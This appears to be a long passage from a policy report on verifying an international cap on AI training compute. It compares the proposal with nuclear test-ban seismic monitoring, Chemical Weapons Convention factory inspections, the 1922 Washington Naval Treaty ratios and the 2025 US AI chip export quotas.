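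Powerful states still have an advantage because the treaty lets governments use evidence from their own national technical means. The United States has kept a separate detection system from the mid-twentieth century. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article on the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, suggests that Washington does not much trust the shared system.

The treaty provides for on-site inspection if the recordings are unclear, but only after it enters into force. Any party could request an inspection, and at least 30 of the 51 members of the organization's Executive Council would have to approve it within 96 hours of receiving the request. Inspectors would have to arrive within six days of the request, and the inspected state could not keep them out of the suspected site. Under the 1990 protocol, neither superpower needed a third government's approval to inspect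 the other. The later treaty would require other governments' approval, but it would let a small state request an inspection of a large one.

### What the network has detected

North Korea's tests are the best evidence of how well the network performs. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported in April 2026 that the network had detected all six, including the smallest one in 2006. The network was far from finished then, and even by January 2011 only 79 percent of it was in place.

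North Korea has never signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Seismic stations in neighboring countries and farther away could still record its nuclear tests, because seismic waves cross borders whether or not a government agrees to monitoring.

However, North Korea announced these tests, so they are weak evidence of how well the network would detect a test that a country tried to hide. Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, put the smallest nuclear test explosion the network can reliably detect at about 500 tonnes of TNT. That is about 3 percent of the Hiroshima yield and one three-hundredth of the 1974 limit. A country could test below this level without the network identifying the explosion.

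The network can also help clear a country of suspicion. After two seismic events in northern Iran in late 2024, people on social media claimed that Iran had secretly tested a weapon. Robert Floyd, who heads the organization, rejected the claim.

Host countries can interfere with the monitoring stations on their soil. After an explosion at a Russian military test site in August 2019, four of Russia's radionuclide stations stopped sending data, and two resumed within two weeks. Some people suspected that Russia had switched them off to hide unusually high radiation. Switching off stations would hide a nuclear test less effectively, because seismic stations in other countries would still detect a large explosion.

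### Forty-four required ratifications

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty needed only two ratifications to enter into force, while the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs 44. These must come from all the states on a list of those that took part in the Conference on Disarmament and had nuclear power plants or research reactors. The rule was meant to ensure that no country able to build a bomb could stay out while the others gave up testing. But it also lets any one of the 44 block the treaty for everyone.

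As of November 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it. Nine of the 44 were still missing, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported:

- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
- Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023.

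Seven of these nine states have nuclear weapons. Britain and France are the only nuclear-armed states whose ratifications of the treaty still stand.

The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, far short of the two thirds required for approval. Russia said in 2023 that it was revoking its ratification to put itself on the same footing as the United States, but it did not withdraw its signature or leave the monitoring system. It still hosts 32 of the system's facilities, more than any country except the United States, and has said it will not test unless the United States does.

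Most countries behave as if the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty were in force. There have been fewer than 12 nuclear tests since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 before. India, Pakistan and North Korea conducted all the declared tests since then, and none of the three has signed the treaty. States that have signed but not ratified it still have a duty under international law not to undermine it. The older nuclear powers probably also refrain from testing partly because they can maintain their weapons with computer simulations. The United States has relied on such methods since its last test in 1992.

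The 44-state rule has not prevented a near-universal halt to testing. Its main drawback is the lack of inspections, and that drawback became clear in 2026.

### Accusations and threats of renewed testing

On October 30, 2025, Donald Trump announced he had told the Department of War to start testing American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) discussed what he might have meant in the arms control podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing*. The Department of Energy, not the Department of War, handles nuclear tests, and some people thought Trump was talking about missiles. Other officials gave conflicting explanations. Vladimir Putin said Russia would hold a full nuclear test if the United States did, and Moscow ordered preparations at Novaya Zemlya as a precaution.

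In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, said that China had held nuclear explosive tests and had prepared for others with "designated yields in the hundreds of tons", as quoted in NTD's *US Releases New Details on Alleged 2020 Chinese Nuclear Test*. Tests of that size would be around or below the smallest the network can reliably identify. Floyd replied on February 6 that the network had found nothing resembling a nuclear test explosion on June 22, 2020, the date of the alleged test.

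Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion about 720 kilometers away at Lop Nor, the Chinese test site (Landay, 2026, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*). He ruled out an earthquake or mining. He said China had hidden the test by decoupling, which means exploding the device in a large underground chamber so that weaker waves reach the surrounding rock.

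The station in Kazakhstan belongs to the shared network, so the United States was using the network's own data to accuse another signatory. Yeaw had described a single explosion, but in a second statement from the organization, Floyd (2026) said the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, at coordinates about 60 kilometers from each other. Floyd said both were far too weak for anyone to determine their cause from these data alone. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reported that the Chinese embassy called the accusation "entirely unfounded" and an excuse for the United States to resume testing.

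The public evidence does not show that China tested a weapon, but a small decoupled test could produce similar recordings. Under the treaty, inspectors could go to Lop Nor to investigate. Floyd pointed out that this can happen only once the treaty is in force, as EFE's *CTBTO confirma que hubo dos detonaciones en 2020 en China* reported. China and its accuser are both among the nine states that must still ratify the treaty before it can enter into force.

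On September 30, 2026, the United States set off ordinary explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026). The explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled test, and *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects it with the allegation against China. Better American instruments may help Washington decide what happened at Lop Nor, but they will do less to convince other governments, which would have to trust the Americans' reading of their own data.

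The threats have continued. In September 2026 a Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman said that Trump's instruction to begin preparing for tests directly threatened the moratorium, according to *Захарова* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT. In November Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian envoy in Vienna, promised "proportional" countermeasures if any country tested, El Comercio's *Rusia advierte contra la reanudación de pruebas nucleares en el mundo* reported. Floyd told Kommersant the same month that a test by one major power would very probably lead others to follow. When the 1974 treaty bound the two superpowers, they did not respond in kind to a 660-kiloton Chinese explosion, but under a complete ban an alleged explosion perhaps a thousand times smaller has become an argument for ending the moratorium.

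### Whether a similar network could monitor training runs

The test ban shows that states with unequal means of checking on each other can rely on a shared sensor network, provided that the activity they want to limit sends a signal across borders, as a large nuclear explosion does. A training run sends no such signal, since satellites can reveal a large data center but not the number of operations used to train a model.

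Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly optimistic that states could verify rules on large-scale AI training, but not from a distance. His approach relies on declared data centers, verification mechanisms built into the chips, and inspectors who check that nobody has tampered with them. He thinks the main difficulties could become manageable if researchers first develop secure ways to inspect hardware without exposing the data on it, and states start with a limited system they can expand. His closest nuclear comparison is the inspection of civilian nuclear facilities. An early version of that system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to find secret ones. A seismic network does not have this weakness, because it records explosions at undeclared sites as readily as at declared ones.

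States could still copy the CTBTO's institutions. An agency for a compute cap could collect readings from chips and reports from inspectors, give every member the same findings, and charge rich states more than poor ones. A country with few chips and little intelligence capability could then check on the United States or China. Sharing the underlying data would be harder than it is for the CTBTO, because records from inside a data center might reveal how a company trains its models, while recordings of ground motion reveal few secrets.

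The agency would also depend more on the permission of those it monitors than the seismic network does. When Russia's radionuclide stations stopped sending data in 2019, stations in other countries could still detect an explosion. If a data center's operator disabled the meters on its chips, the agency would know that the readings had stopped, but it could not get the missing count from instruments in another country. A state that refused to join, as North Korea refused to join the test ban, would have no meters or inspectors.

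## The Chemical Weapons Convention: how a treaty between states reaches private companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It entered into force in April 1997 and has 193 parties. Much of the activity it covers takes place in private factories, because companies need chemicals that can be used to make weapons for ordinary products too. A chemist can turn thiodiglycol into mustard gas in one step, but manufacturers also use it in ballpoint pen ink. The negotiators therefore could not rely on the first of the five conditions, that states run the limited activity themselves.

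The convention has separate rules for weapons and for industry. Governments had to declare and destroy their chemical weapons, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all of the declared stockpile, about 72,300 tons. Companies may still make most of the chemicals on the treaty's lists, in any quantity, for peaceful purposes. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, visit factories to check. By the end of August 2025 they had made 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference.

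### From the treaty to the factory

The *Chemical Weapons Convention* binds companies through governments, because a company cannot join the convention and the OPCW cannot fine one. Article VII requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids the state to do, and to back the prohibition with criminal law. That law must also cover the country's citizens abroad, but not necessarily its companies there. A firm's foreign factory therefore falls mainly under the host country's law. ByteDance's rented chips in Malaysia would likewise fall mainly under Malaysian law if a compute cap used the wording of the 1974 test ban treaty.

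Each party must also set up a national authority, the office that deals with both the OPCW and companies. Britain's collects information from about 350 organizations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The act obliges companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to supply this information and to let OPCW inspectors in. Anyone who wants to make, keep or use the most toxic ones needs a license.

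Companies report to the national authority, which combines their reports into a national declaration and sends it to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year. The OPCW then decides which plants to visit. India's national authority, the NACWC, tells companies in its *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms* that the OPCW will first visit a plant within a year of its declaration if the plant is above the inspection threshold for chemicals on the second of the treaty's three lists. For less dangerous classes of plant, the OPCW chooses sites largely at random.

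The OPCW gives the host government 48 hours' notice of a visit to a plant on the second list and 120 hours for the less dangerous classes. Inspectors tour the plant, compare its equipment and records with the declaration, and may ask for samples. According to the UK government's *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016), the aim is essentially to verify the declaration and confirm that the plant's activities are consistent with the convention. Officials from the national authority accompany the inspectors. In India, their tasks include clearing up the inspectors' doubts and protecting the plant's confidential information, according to a guide from the NACWC.

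### Which plants must declare and which can expect inspectors

The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin and other toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, but companies do not make them in large commercial quantities. Companies make Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk for major industrial uses. A fourth class covers plants that make other carbon-based chemicals and might be able to switch to making weapons.

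The convention's Verification Annex sets the thresholds for declaring and inspecting these plants. FAS and the South African legal site acts.co.za reproduce parts of the annex. The figures are for one year.

| Class | Declaration required above | Routine inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 0.0001 tonnes (100 grams) at a research, medical or pharmaceutical laboratory | Every declared facility |
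| Schedule 2, part A: the incapacitating agent BZ | 0.001 tonnes | 0.01 tonnes |
| Schedule 2, part A: other chemicals | 0.1 tonnes | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other carbon-based chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The inspection threshold is generally ten times the declaration threshold, as NACWC's *Thresholds* explains, although for Schedule 3 it is less than seven times. Only Schedule 1 has a cap like the one in the 1974 treaty. No party may hold more than a total of one tonne of these chemicals at any time for permitted purposes.

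Suppose a factory made 120 tonnes of triethanolamine last year. This Schedule 3 chemical is used in cosmetics and detergents, but also to make a type of mustard gas. The factory's output was four times the declaration threshold, so its owner must report it. The owner gives only a range, in this case 30 to 200 tonnes, which keeps the exact output from competitors. The output was 80 tonnes below the inspection threshold, so this chemical won't trigger a routine inspection. The factory could still receive one if it also made more than 200 tonnes of other carbon-based chemicals.

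A company might try to stay below a threshold by dividing production among several plants. British guidance prevents this within a single site. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) gives the example of three plants on one site that make 20, 25 and 15 kilograms of a Schedule 2 chemical. Their total of 60 kilograms is below the 100-kilogram threshold, so the company doesn't have to report them. If the total were above 100, it would have to report on each plant, even if none had reached 100 alone. But if the company made 60 kilograms at each of two separate sites, it wouldn't have to report either. A compute cap would need a stricter rule that added up the compute a developer used at all its sites.

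### The chemical industry's part in the treaty

Chemical companies took part in the negotiations from the 1980s. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented the large American producers, advised the diplomats in Geneva. In 1989 companies from many countries met government officials in Canberra and supported a ban. They had little to lose because they did not sell chemical weapons, and they did not want the public to associate them with any. They worried that inspections would expose trade secrets and interrupt production.

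Governments tested the idea through mock inspections of working factories, including one the United States held in 1989 at a plant in West Virginia. The trials let companies find out which rooms and records would reveal too much while there was still time to change the draft treaty. By the time the US Senate voted on the convention in April 1997, the association was lobbying for it.

### How the United States put the convention into law

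Senate approval did not by itself let foreign inspectors into private American factories. The US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, and in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that government safety inspectors needed a warrant if a company refused them entry. Congress dealt with this in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998.

Under the act, officials first ask the owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant. It must show a judge that the plant falls under the convention and that the OPCW selected it by neutral rules, but it does not need to suspect the company of wrongdoing. The standard is higher for a challenge inspection, which another country demands because it suspects a violation. If the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable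 cause, so the other country's suspicion might not be enough.

A company that refuses a lawful inspection faces a civil penalty, which the act originally set at up to $25,000, and anyone who knowingly refuses one can go to prison for up to a year. A fine of that size would hardly matter to a company whose training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The Commerce Department wrote the detailed rules for industry. According to vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, every declared Schedule 1 facility is subject to routine inspection, but a Schedule 2 plant is subject to it only if it makes, processes or consumes more than the threshold amount. The department did not issue these rules until December 1999, and OPCW inspectors first visited American commercial plants in 2000. By then, competitors in other countries had been receiving inspectors for about three years. A compute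 cap could start just as unevenly if some parties passed their laws years before others.

The act also made it a crime for individuals to use toxic chemicals as weapons. Federal prosecutors used this provision against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had put irritant chemicals on the car and mailbox of her husband's lover. In 2014 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because Congress had not clearly indicated that the act covered such a local crime. A government that has promised to control private conduct may therefore find that its courts read the law more narrowly than its prosecutors do.

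### Keeping company secrets

The convention's annex on confidential information requires OPCW staff to sign secrecy agreements and lets them see a company's information only if they need it for their work. In the United States, the 1998 act exempts this information from freedom of information requests and makes it a crime for an official to disclose it. A company that loses trade secrets because of an inspection can sue the US government for damages.

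The OPCW observes these confidentiality duties even when the secret is well known. One of the eight states that declared they had possessed chemical weapons asked the organization to protect its name. OPCW (2025) still calls it "a State Party" in its report on 2024, long after outside writers identified it as South Korea.

Outsiders may still try to steal what the inspectors collect. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that the organization blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails in the roughly five months since the council's previous session. It also stopped an advanced malware campaign of a type that could have given attackers access to confidential information. An agency that held records from the leading AI companies would probably be a more attractive target.

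### Trade limits on states outside the convention

Parties may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the convention. The ban on Schedule 2 trade began in April 2000, three years after entry into force, which gave governments time to join. Parties may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to these countries, but the buyer's government must certify that the chemicals are for peaceful use.

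These limits gave chemical companies a reason to want their own governments to join the treaty. If the Senate had rejected it, American firms would in time have lost customers and suppliers in every country that had joined. The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales. The industry's support was unusual, since the treaty would subject it to new inspections, and it made it easier for senators who cared about business to vote for ratification.

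The limits' influence on governments is harder to judge. Nearly all states joined, but many had no chemical weapons and little chemical industry, so they gave up little by joining. Despite the trade ban, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified.

The ban also covers only a small part of the trade. In 2023, parties reported transfers of about 9,336 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals, which outsiders cannot buy, and about 569,311 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals. The banned chemicals made up less than 2 percent of the total by weight. Seven parties reported selling Schedule 3 chemicals to three states outside the convention that year. A ban on selling AI chips to outsiders could put more pressure on them, because few companies can make the most advanced chips and buyers would struggle to find another supplier.

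Unlike the four outside states, Taiwan cannot join, because most governments do not recognize it as a state. The trade limits can therefore affect its companies even if its government wants to comply. This problem would be more serious for a compute treaty, since Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips.

### Exemptions, missing laws and rare visits

The 1998 act weakened some of the obligations the United States had accepted. It lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, a right the convention does not give. It also bars samples from leaving the country for analysis. The act exempted some mixtures with low concentrations of listed chemicals, so fewer plants had to submit declarations. Specialists such as Amy Smithson warned that other governments would copy these exemptions.

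In practice, they have probably done limited damage. No president is known to have used the power to refuse, and inspectors usually analyze routine samples on site with their own equipment. The rule on samples would matter more in a serious dispute, because a result that only American laboratories could check would not convince a government that distrusts Washington.

Some parties to the convention have never passed adequate laws to implement it. The OPCW's background paper covers 24 states that belong to a conference on weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Fourteen had comprehensive legislation, five had partial laws and five had none, but two of those last five had not joined the convention. Without adequate laws, a national authority may be unable to require companies to submit reports or admit inspectors.

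Declarations also arrive late. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists only 72 parties that had sent in their figures for 2025 by the deadline of March 31, 2026, and six of those had nothing to declare. Kuwait submitted its figures for 2024 almost a year late. Many of the missing states have little or no relevant industry, but that is not true of Singapore, which told the OPCW that it expected difficulty meeting the 2026 deadline.

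Even when the figures arrive, they are often inconsistent. Both the exporting and the importing country report large shipments of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, so the OPCW can compare the two reports. Of 807 such transfers in 2023, 567 did not match. A compute agency could similarly compare the chip time a cloud provider sold with the chip time its customers reported using. Judging by the chemical figures, it would probably find many mismatches with innocent explanations, which would make a deliberate one hard to spot.

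At the end of 2024, parties had 5,502 declarable facilities, and 5,072 of these, in 80 countries, were open to inspection. In 2025, the OPCW inspected 200 facilities in 39 countries.

| Class | Facilities open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2025 | Average interval at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 49 | 4.7 years |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
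| Other chemical production | 4,441 | 130 | 34 years |

The OPCW sensibly concentrates its small inspectorate on the most dangerous chemicals. Random selection also means that the owner of an ordinary plant can never rule out an inspection. But if all plants in the last class were equally likely to be inspected, each would have only about a one in four chance of an inspection in ten years. That is enough to encourage careful paperwork, but a company determined to cheat might accept the risk.

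The number of inspections has not returned to its pre-pandemic level. The OPCW carried out 241 a year from 2015 to 2019 and about 80 in each of the next two years. It plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but in March 2026 the director-general warned that worsening security, higher travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan.

Inspectors do find mistakes on these visits. In 2024, they raised issues that required further attention at 11 plants and recommended additions to the declarations at 108. Three other visits were unnecessary because errors in the declarations had put the plants on the inspection list.

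Routine inspections are much less useful against undeclared sites. Syria joined in 2013 and declared more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents. The OPCW saw them destroyed but could never confirm that the declaration was complete. It now thinks that more than 100 locations may have been part of the program. These were government sites, but a company could hide a factory from routine inspectors in the same way.

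The convention's remedy is the challenge inspection. Any party can demand one at short notice anywhere in another party's territory, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. Under the later test ban, by contrast, that treaty's own council must vote to approve an inspection. No party to the chemical convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though several have accused others of violations. Scher and colleagues also include challenge inspections in their draft AI agreement, but the chemical convention's record suggests that governments may hesitate to use them.

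### Checking a training run without a sample

Most of the steps that extend the treaty to factories could also work for AI companies. A state that joined a compute cap could pass a law, set up a national authority, require companies and cloud providers to declare large training runs, and admit international inspectors. Separate thresholds for declaration and inspection would keep small developers out of the system. The American warrant procedure shows that inspectors can enter private premises even in a country whose constitution restricts searches.

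Inspectors would have more trouble once they were inside. In a chemical plant they can take a sample and analyze it, and traces of a weapon can last a long time. In August 2025, eight months after the Assad government fell, a sample from an undeclared Syrian site still contained a chemical warfare agent and the products of its decay.

A finished AI model contains no comparable trace of how much computation went into it. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is

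FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the pieces of text that the model processes during training. An inspector with access to the model could count its parameters. If there were 100 billion of them and the company reported 10 trillion tokens, the training run would come to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, safely below a cap of 10^25. If the company had really used 20 trillion tokens, the figure would be 1.2 × 10^25 and the model would be illegal. It would have the same number of parameters in both cases, so the inspector would have to rely on the company's records or on measurements made while the chips were running.

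Chemical inspections differ from AI inspections less than they seem to, since they rarely involve sampling. OPCW inspectors took samples in only six of their 200 industry inspections in 2024 and in none in 2021 or 2022. A sample can identify a chemical, but it can't show how many tonnes of it the plant made that year. To determine whether a plant has crossed the 200-tonne threshold, inspectors have to examine production records and judge what the equipment can produce.

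Inspectors could judge a data center's capacity in a similar way. A site with 1,000 H100s cannot perform more than about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 30 days at 16-bit precision, so no training run confined to that site and month could have reached 10^25 FLOP. The method works for small sites, but a large one could easily exceed the cap, so inspectors would have to find out how much of its computing was training and how much was inference.

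But inspectors at a chemical plant mainly need to know whether it is making something forbidden, and a sample can show that even if the records are false. Under a compute cap, they would need to know only how much computation a company used, so false records would do much more harm. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, which would be far more intrusive than a one-day visit every few decades. They acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. A rival that learned about a chemical process through an inspection would still need years and a new factory to copy it, while anyone who copied a trained model's parameters could run it as soon as they had enough chips.

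AI companies would also have less reason to cooperate than chemical companies did. The convention let the chemical industry keep making and selling its ordinary products, and American firms would have lost some of their exports if the United States had rejected it. A compute cap would bar the largest AI developers from training the models they expect to sell next. Trade limits might still persuade these developers to accept a cap if staying outside the treaty meant losing access to chips, but they would have to give up much more than chemical companies did.

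## Unequal limits: the naval ratios of 1922 and the US chip quotas of 2025

The 150-kiloton limit was the same for both superpowers, and the thresholds in the chemical convention are the same for every country. An equal limit is harder to agree on when the parties start far apart, because the strongest has to give up its lead. An alternative is to give countries different limits. In 1922, five naval powers negotiated unequal limits on the total tonnage of their largest warships. The United States acted alone in January 2025, when it set quotas on how many AI chips most other countries would be able to buy.

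### Tonnage for five navies

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on February 6, 1922. It limited capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers by which governments then judged a navy's strength. The United States and Japan had both begun large building programs that they could hardly afford, and Britain was preparing to build more ships in response. Article III (in the copy hosted by San Diego State University) required all five powers to abandon these programs, and Article IV set a total for each fleet.

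| Party | Total for capital ships, in tons | Share of the American total | Ships of the largest permitted size |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 15 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 15 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 9 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 5 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 5 |

The totals are in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.67 : 1.67. The last column follows from Article V, which allowed no capital ship above 35,000 tons. Because navies had weighed their ships differently, the treaty also defined a "standard displacement", which included crew, ammunition and stores but not fuel.

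The 1922 naval treaty capped both the size of each ship and each power's total tonnage. The 35,000-ton limit per ship was the same for all five powers, but the limits on total tonnage were unequal. The 1974 test ban treaty capped only the yield of each test, so either superpower could have held a hundred 149-kiloton tests in a year without breaking it.

A compute cap is also a limit per unit, in this case a single training run. Governments that wanted to limit total computing capacity as well would have to decide how much each country may have. They can avoid that argument by limiting only single runs.

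A limit on the total can't replace a limit on each unit, though. With 315,000 tons and no limit per ship, Japan could have built five ships of 63,000 tons, each much stronger than any American one. Likewise, a country with a tenth of its rival's chips could train a model with as many operations if it trained for ten times as long.

### Why Japan accepted three fifths

Japanese naval planners wanted 70 percent of the American total. They believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need a large advantage in numbers, and that Japan could defend itself at 70 percent but not at 60. American codebreakers were reading Japanese telegrams during the talks, so the American delegates knew that Tokyo would let its delegation settle for 60 percent if it had to.

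Japan also benefited from the limits, despite its smaller share. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, its chief delegate, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the United States would have to shrink its fleet, making it less of a threat to Japan in the Pacific. If the race had continued, American industry could have built far more battleships than Japan's. Japan was probably better off with three fifths of the tonnage of a limited American fleet than with whatever fraction of an unlimited fleet it could have afforded.

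The three Pacific powers also promised not to build new bases or fortifications across much of the western Pacific, including the American territories of Guam and the Philippines, British Hong Kong, and several of Japan's outlying islands. An American fleet on its way to fight Japan would have had no strong base beyond Hawaii, more than 6,000 kilometers from Tokyo. This strengthened Japan's position in the waters where it expected to fight, despite its 60 percent limit.

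The last dispute was over the new Japanese battleship *Mutsu*, which the Americans counted as unfinished and wanted scrapped. Under the compromise described by the blog Naval Gazing (2018), Japan kept *Mutsu* and scrapped an older ship, the United States completed two battleships that were over 90 percent finished, and Britain, which had none under construction, could build two new ones. The delegates had based the ratio on the fleets that existed or were nearly complete, so each exception for one navy led to a matching exception for the others.

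### Building moved to ships outside the totals

France resented having the same total as Italy. It accepted the figure for capital ships only on condition that the ratio would not apply to smaller vessels. Britain, in turn, would not limit its cruisers while French submarines remained unlimited. The delegates therefore set no total for these classes.

The treaty counted a warship other than an aircraft carrier as a capital ship if it displaced more than 10,000 tons or had guns larger than eight inches. All five navies were soon building cruisers of about 10,000 tons with eight-inch guns, the largest that would not count toward the totals. Most cruisers before 1922 had been considerably smaller, so navies were now building up to the threshold.

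A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed because the United States and Britain could not agree on cruisers. In London in 1930, they and Japan set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan got about 60 percent of the American tonnage in cruisers with eight-inch guns, 70 percent in destroyers and equal tonnage in submarines. France and Italy did not accept these totals. All five countries did agree not to start building replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

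The 1922 treaty set separate total limits for aircraft carriers, though hardly any country had built one yet. According to a U.S. Navy history, the battleship allowances were mostly full and the carrier allowances mostly empty. The treaty also let each power convert two existing capital ship hulls into carriers of up to 33,000 tons, although the normal limit was 27,000. The United States and Japan each converted two hulls that they would otherwise have had to scrap. Both Japanese conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. By then carriers were becoming more important than battleships, which had been the negotiators' main concern.

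Japan also exploited the 1922 treaty's exemption for carriers of 10,000 tons or less by designing the *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons. The 1930 treaty ended this exemption.

Chip designers have worked around limits as the naval architects did. When the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers that fell just outside the restrictions. Under a compute cap, developers would have the same reason to move work into whatever the rules did not count, such as post-training if only pre-training counted.

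### Counting ships and weighing them

The Washington treaty had no inspectors. Each power had to tell the others when it began and finished a capital ship, and give its displacement and main dimensions. The others could compare these reports with budgets, newspapers and what their naval attachés saw. A battleship took about three years to build in a well-known shipyard, so no navy could hide an extra one for long.

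However, the treaty gave countries no right to inspect each other's ships, so they could not check the declared weights. Several Italian and Japanese cruisers exceeded their declared 10,000 tons by a tenth or more. In 1936 an explosion damaged one of the Italian ships, the *Gorizia*, and it had to enter a British dry dock at Gibraltar, where British naval engineers could tell that it was too heavy.

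So the powers could check the number of ships much more reliably than the size of each. With AI, outsiders can likewise estimate how many chips a country has but not how many operations went into training one model. A limit on total capacity would therefore be easier to check than a limit on training runs, though harder to negotiate.

### Japan's notice of withdrawal

The ratio was unpopular in the Japanese navy from the start, and the 1930 treaty made it a public issue. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi a few weeks after his government ratified that treaty, and Hamaguchi died of the wound the next year. At talks in London in 1934, Japan demanded a common upper limit for all the main navies. The United States and Britain refused.

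On December 29, 1934, Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. In November 1937 Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, which displaced about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the old limit.

The United States, Britain and France had meanwhile signed another treaty in March 1936, which dropped the limits on total tonnage and limited only individual ships. According to the text at the National Library of New Zealand, battleships could still be no larger than 35,000 tons, with guns of up to 14 inches. The gun limit had an exception in case one of the Washington powers stayed out, as Japan did. In 1938 the three governments raised the size limit to 45,000 tons because they believed Japan was building larger ships. Though the superpowers could later ignore a Chinese test many times the size of their own limit, the naval powers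 could not ignore a rival with the world's third-largest fleet.

Inequality was one cause of the treaty's end among others. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931 and then announced that it would leave the League of Nations, and a government set on conquest in China might have abandoned an equal limit too. But the ratio gave the treaty's opponents a simple grievance. It could change only if all five powers agreed, and the two with the largest shares had little reason to agree.

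### Country groups and chip quotas in 2025

In the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS wanted American chips to spread to countries it trusted without helping hostile states develop weapons, mount cyberattacks or conduct mass surveillance. Companies would have had to comply from May 15, 2025.

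The rule also covered chips that foreign factories made with American technology, such as those Nvidia has made in Taiwan. It sorted the world into three groups, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists in full:

- The top group was the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips for use within the group without a quota.
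- The bottom group was Macau and 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS would normally refuse a license.
- The middle group was everyone else, from India and Brazil to Switzerland and Poland. These countries had quotas.

BIS set the quotas in total processing performance, or TPP, which can be calculated for one chip as

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

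An H100 at 16-bit precision scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Its score is the same at 8-bit precision, because it runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. The regulation's limits, from the unofficial copy in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), convert as follows.

| Who or what the limit covered | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents, about |
|---|---|---|
| One middle-group country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
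| The same country, if its government gave the US assurances | Up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| Small orders by one buyer, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One approved national operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same operator, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives almost the same numbers of chips.

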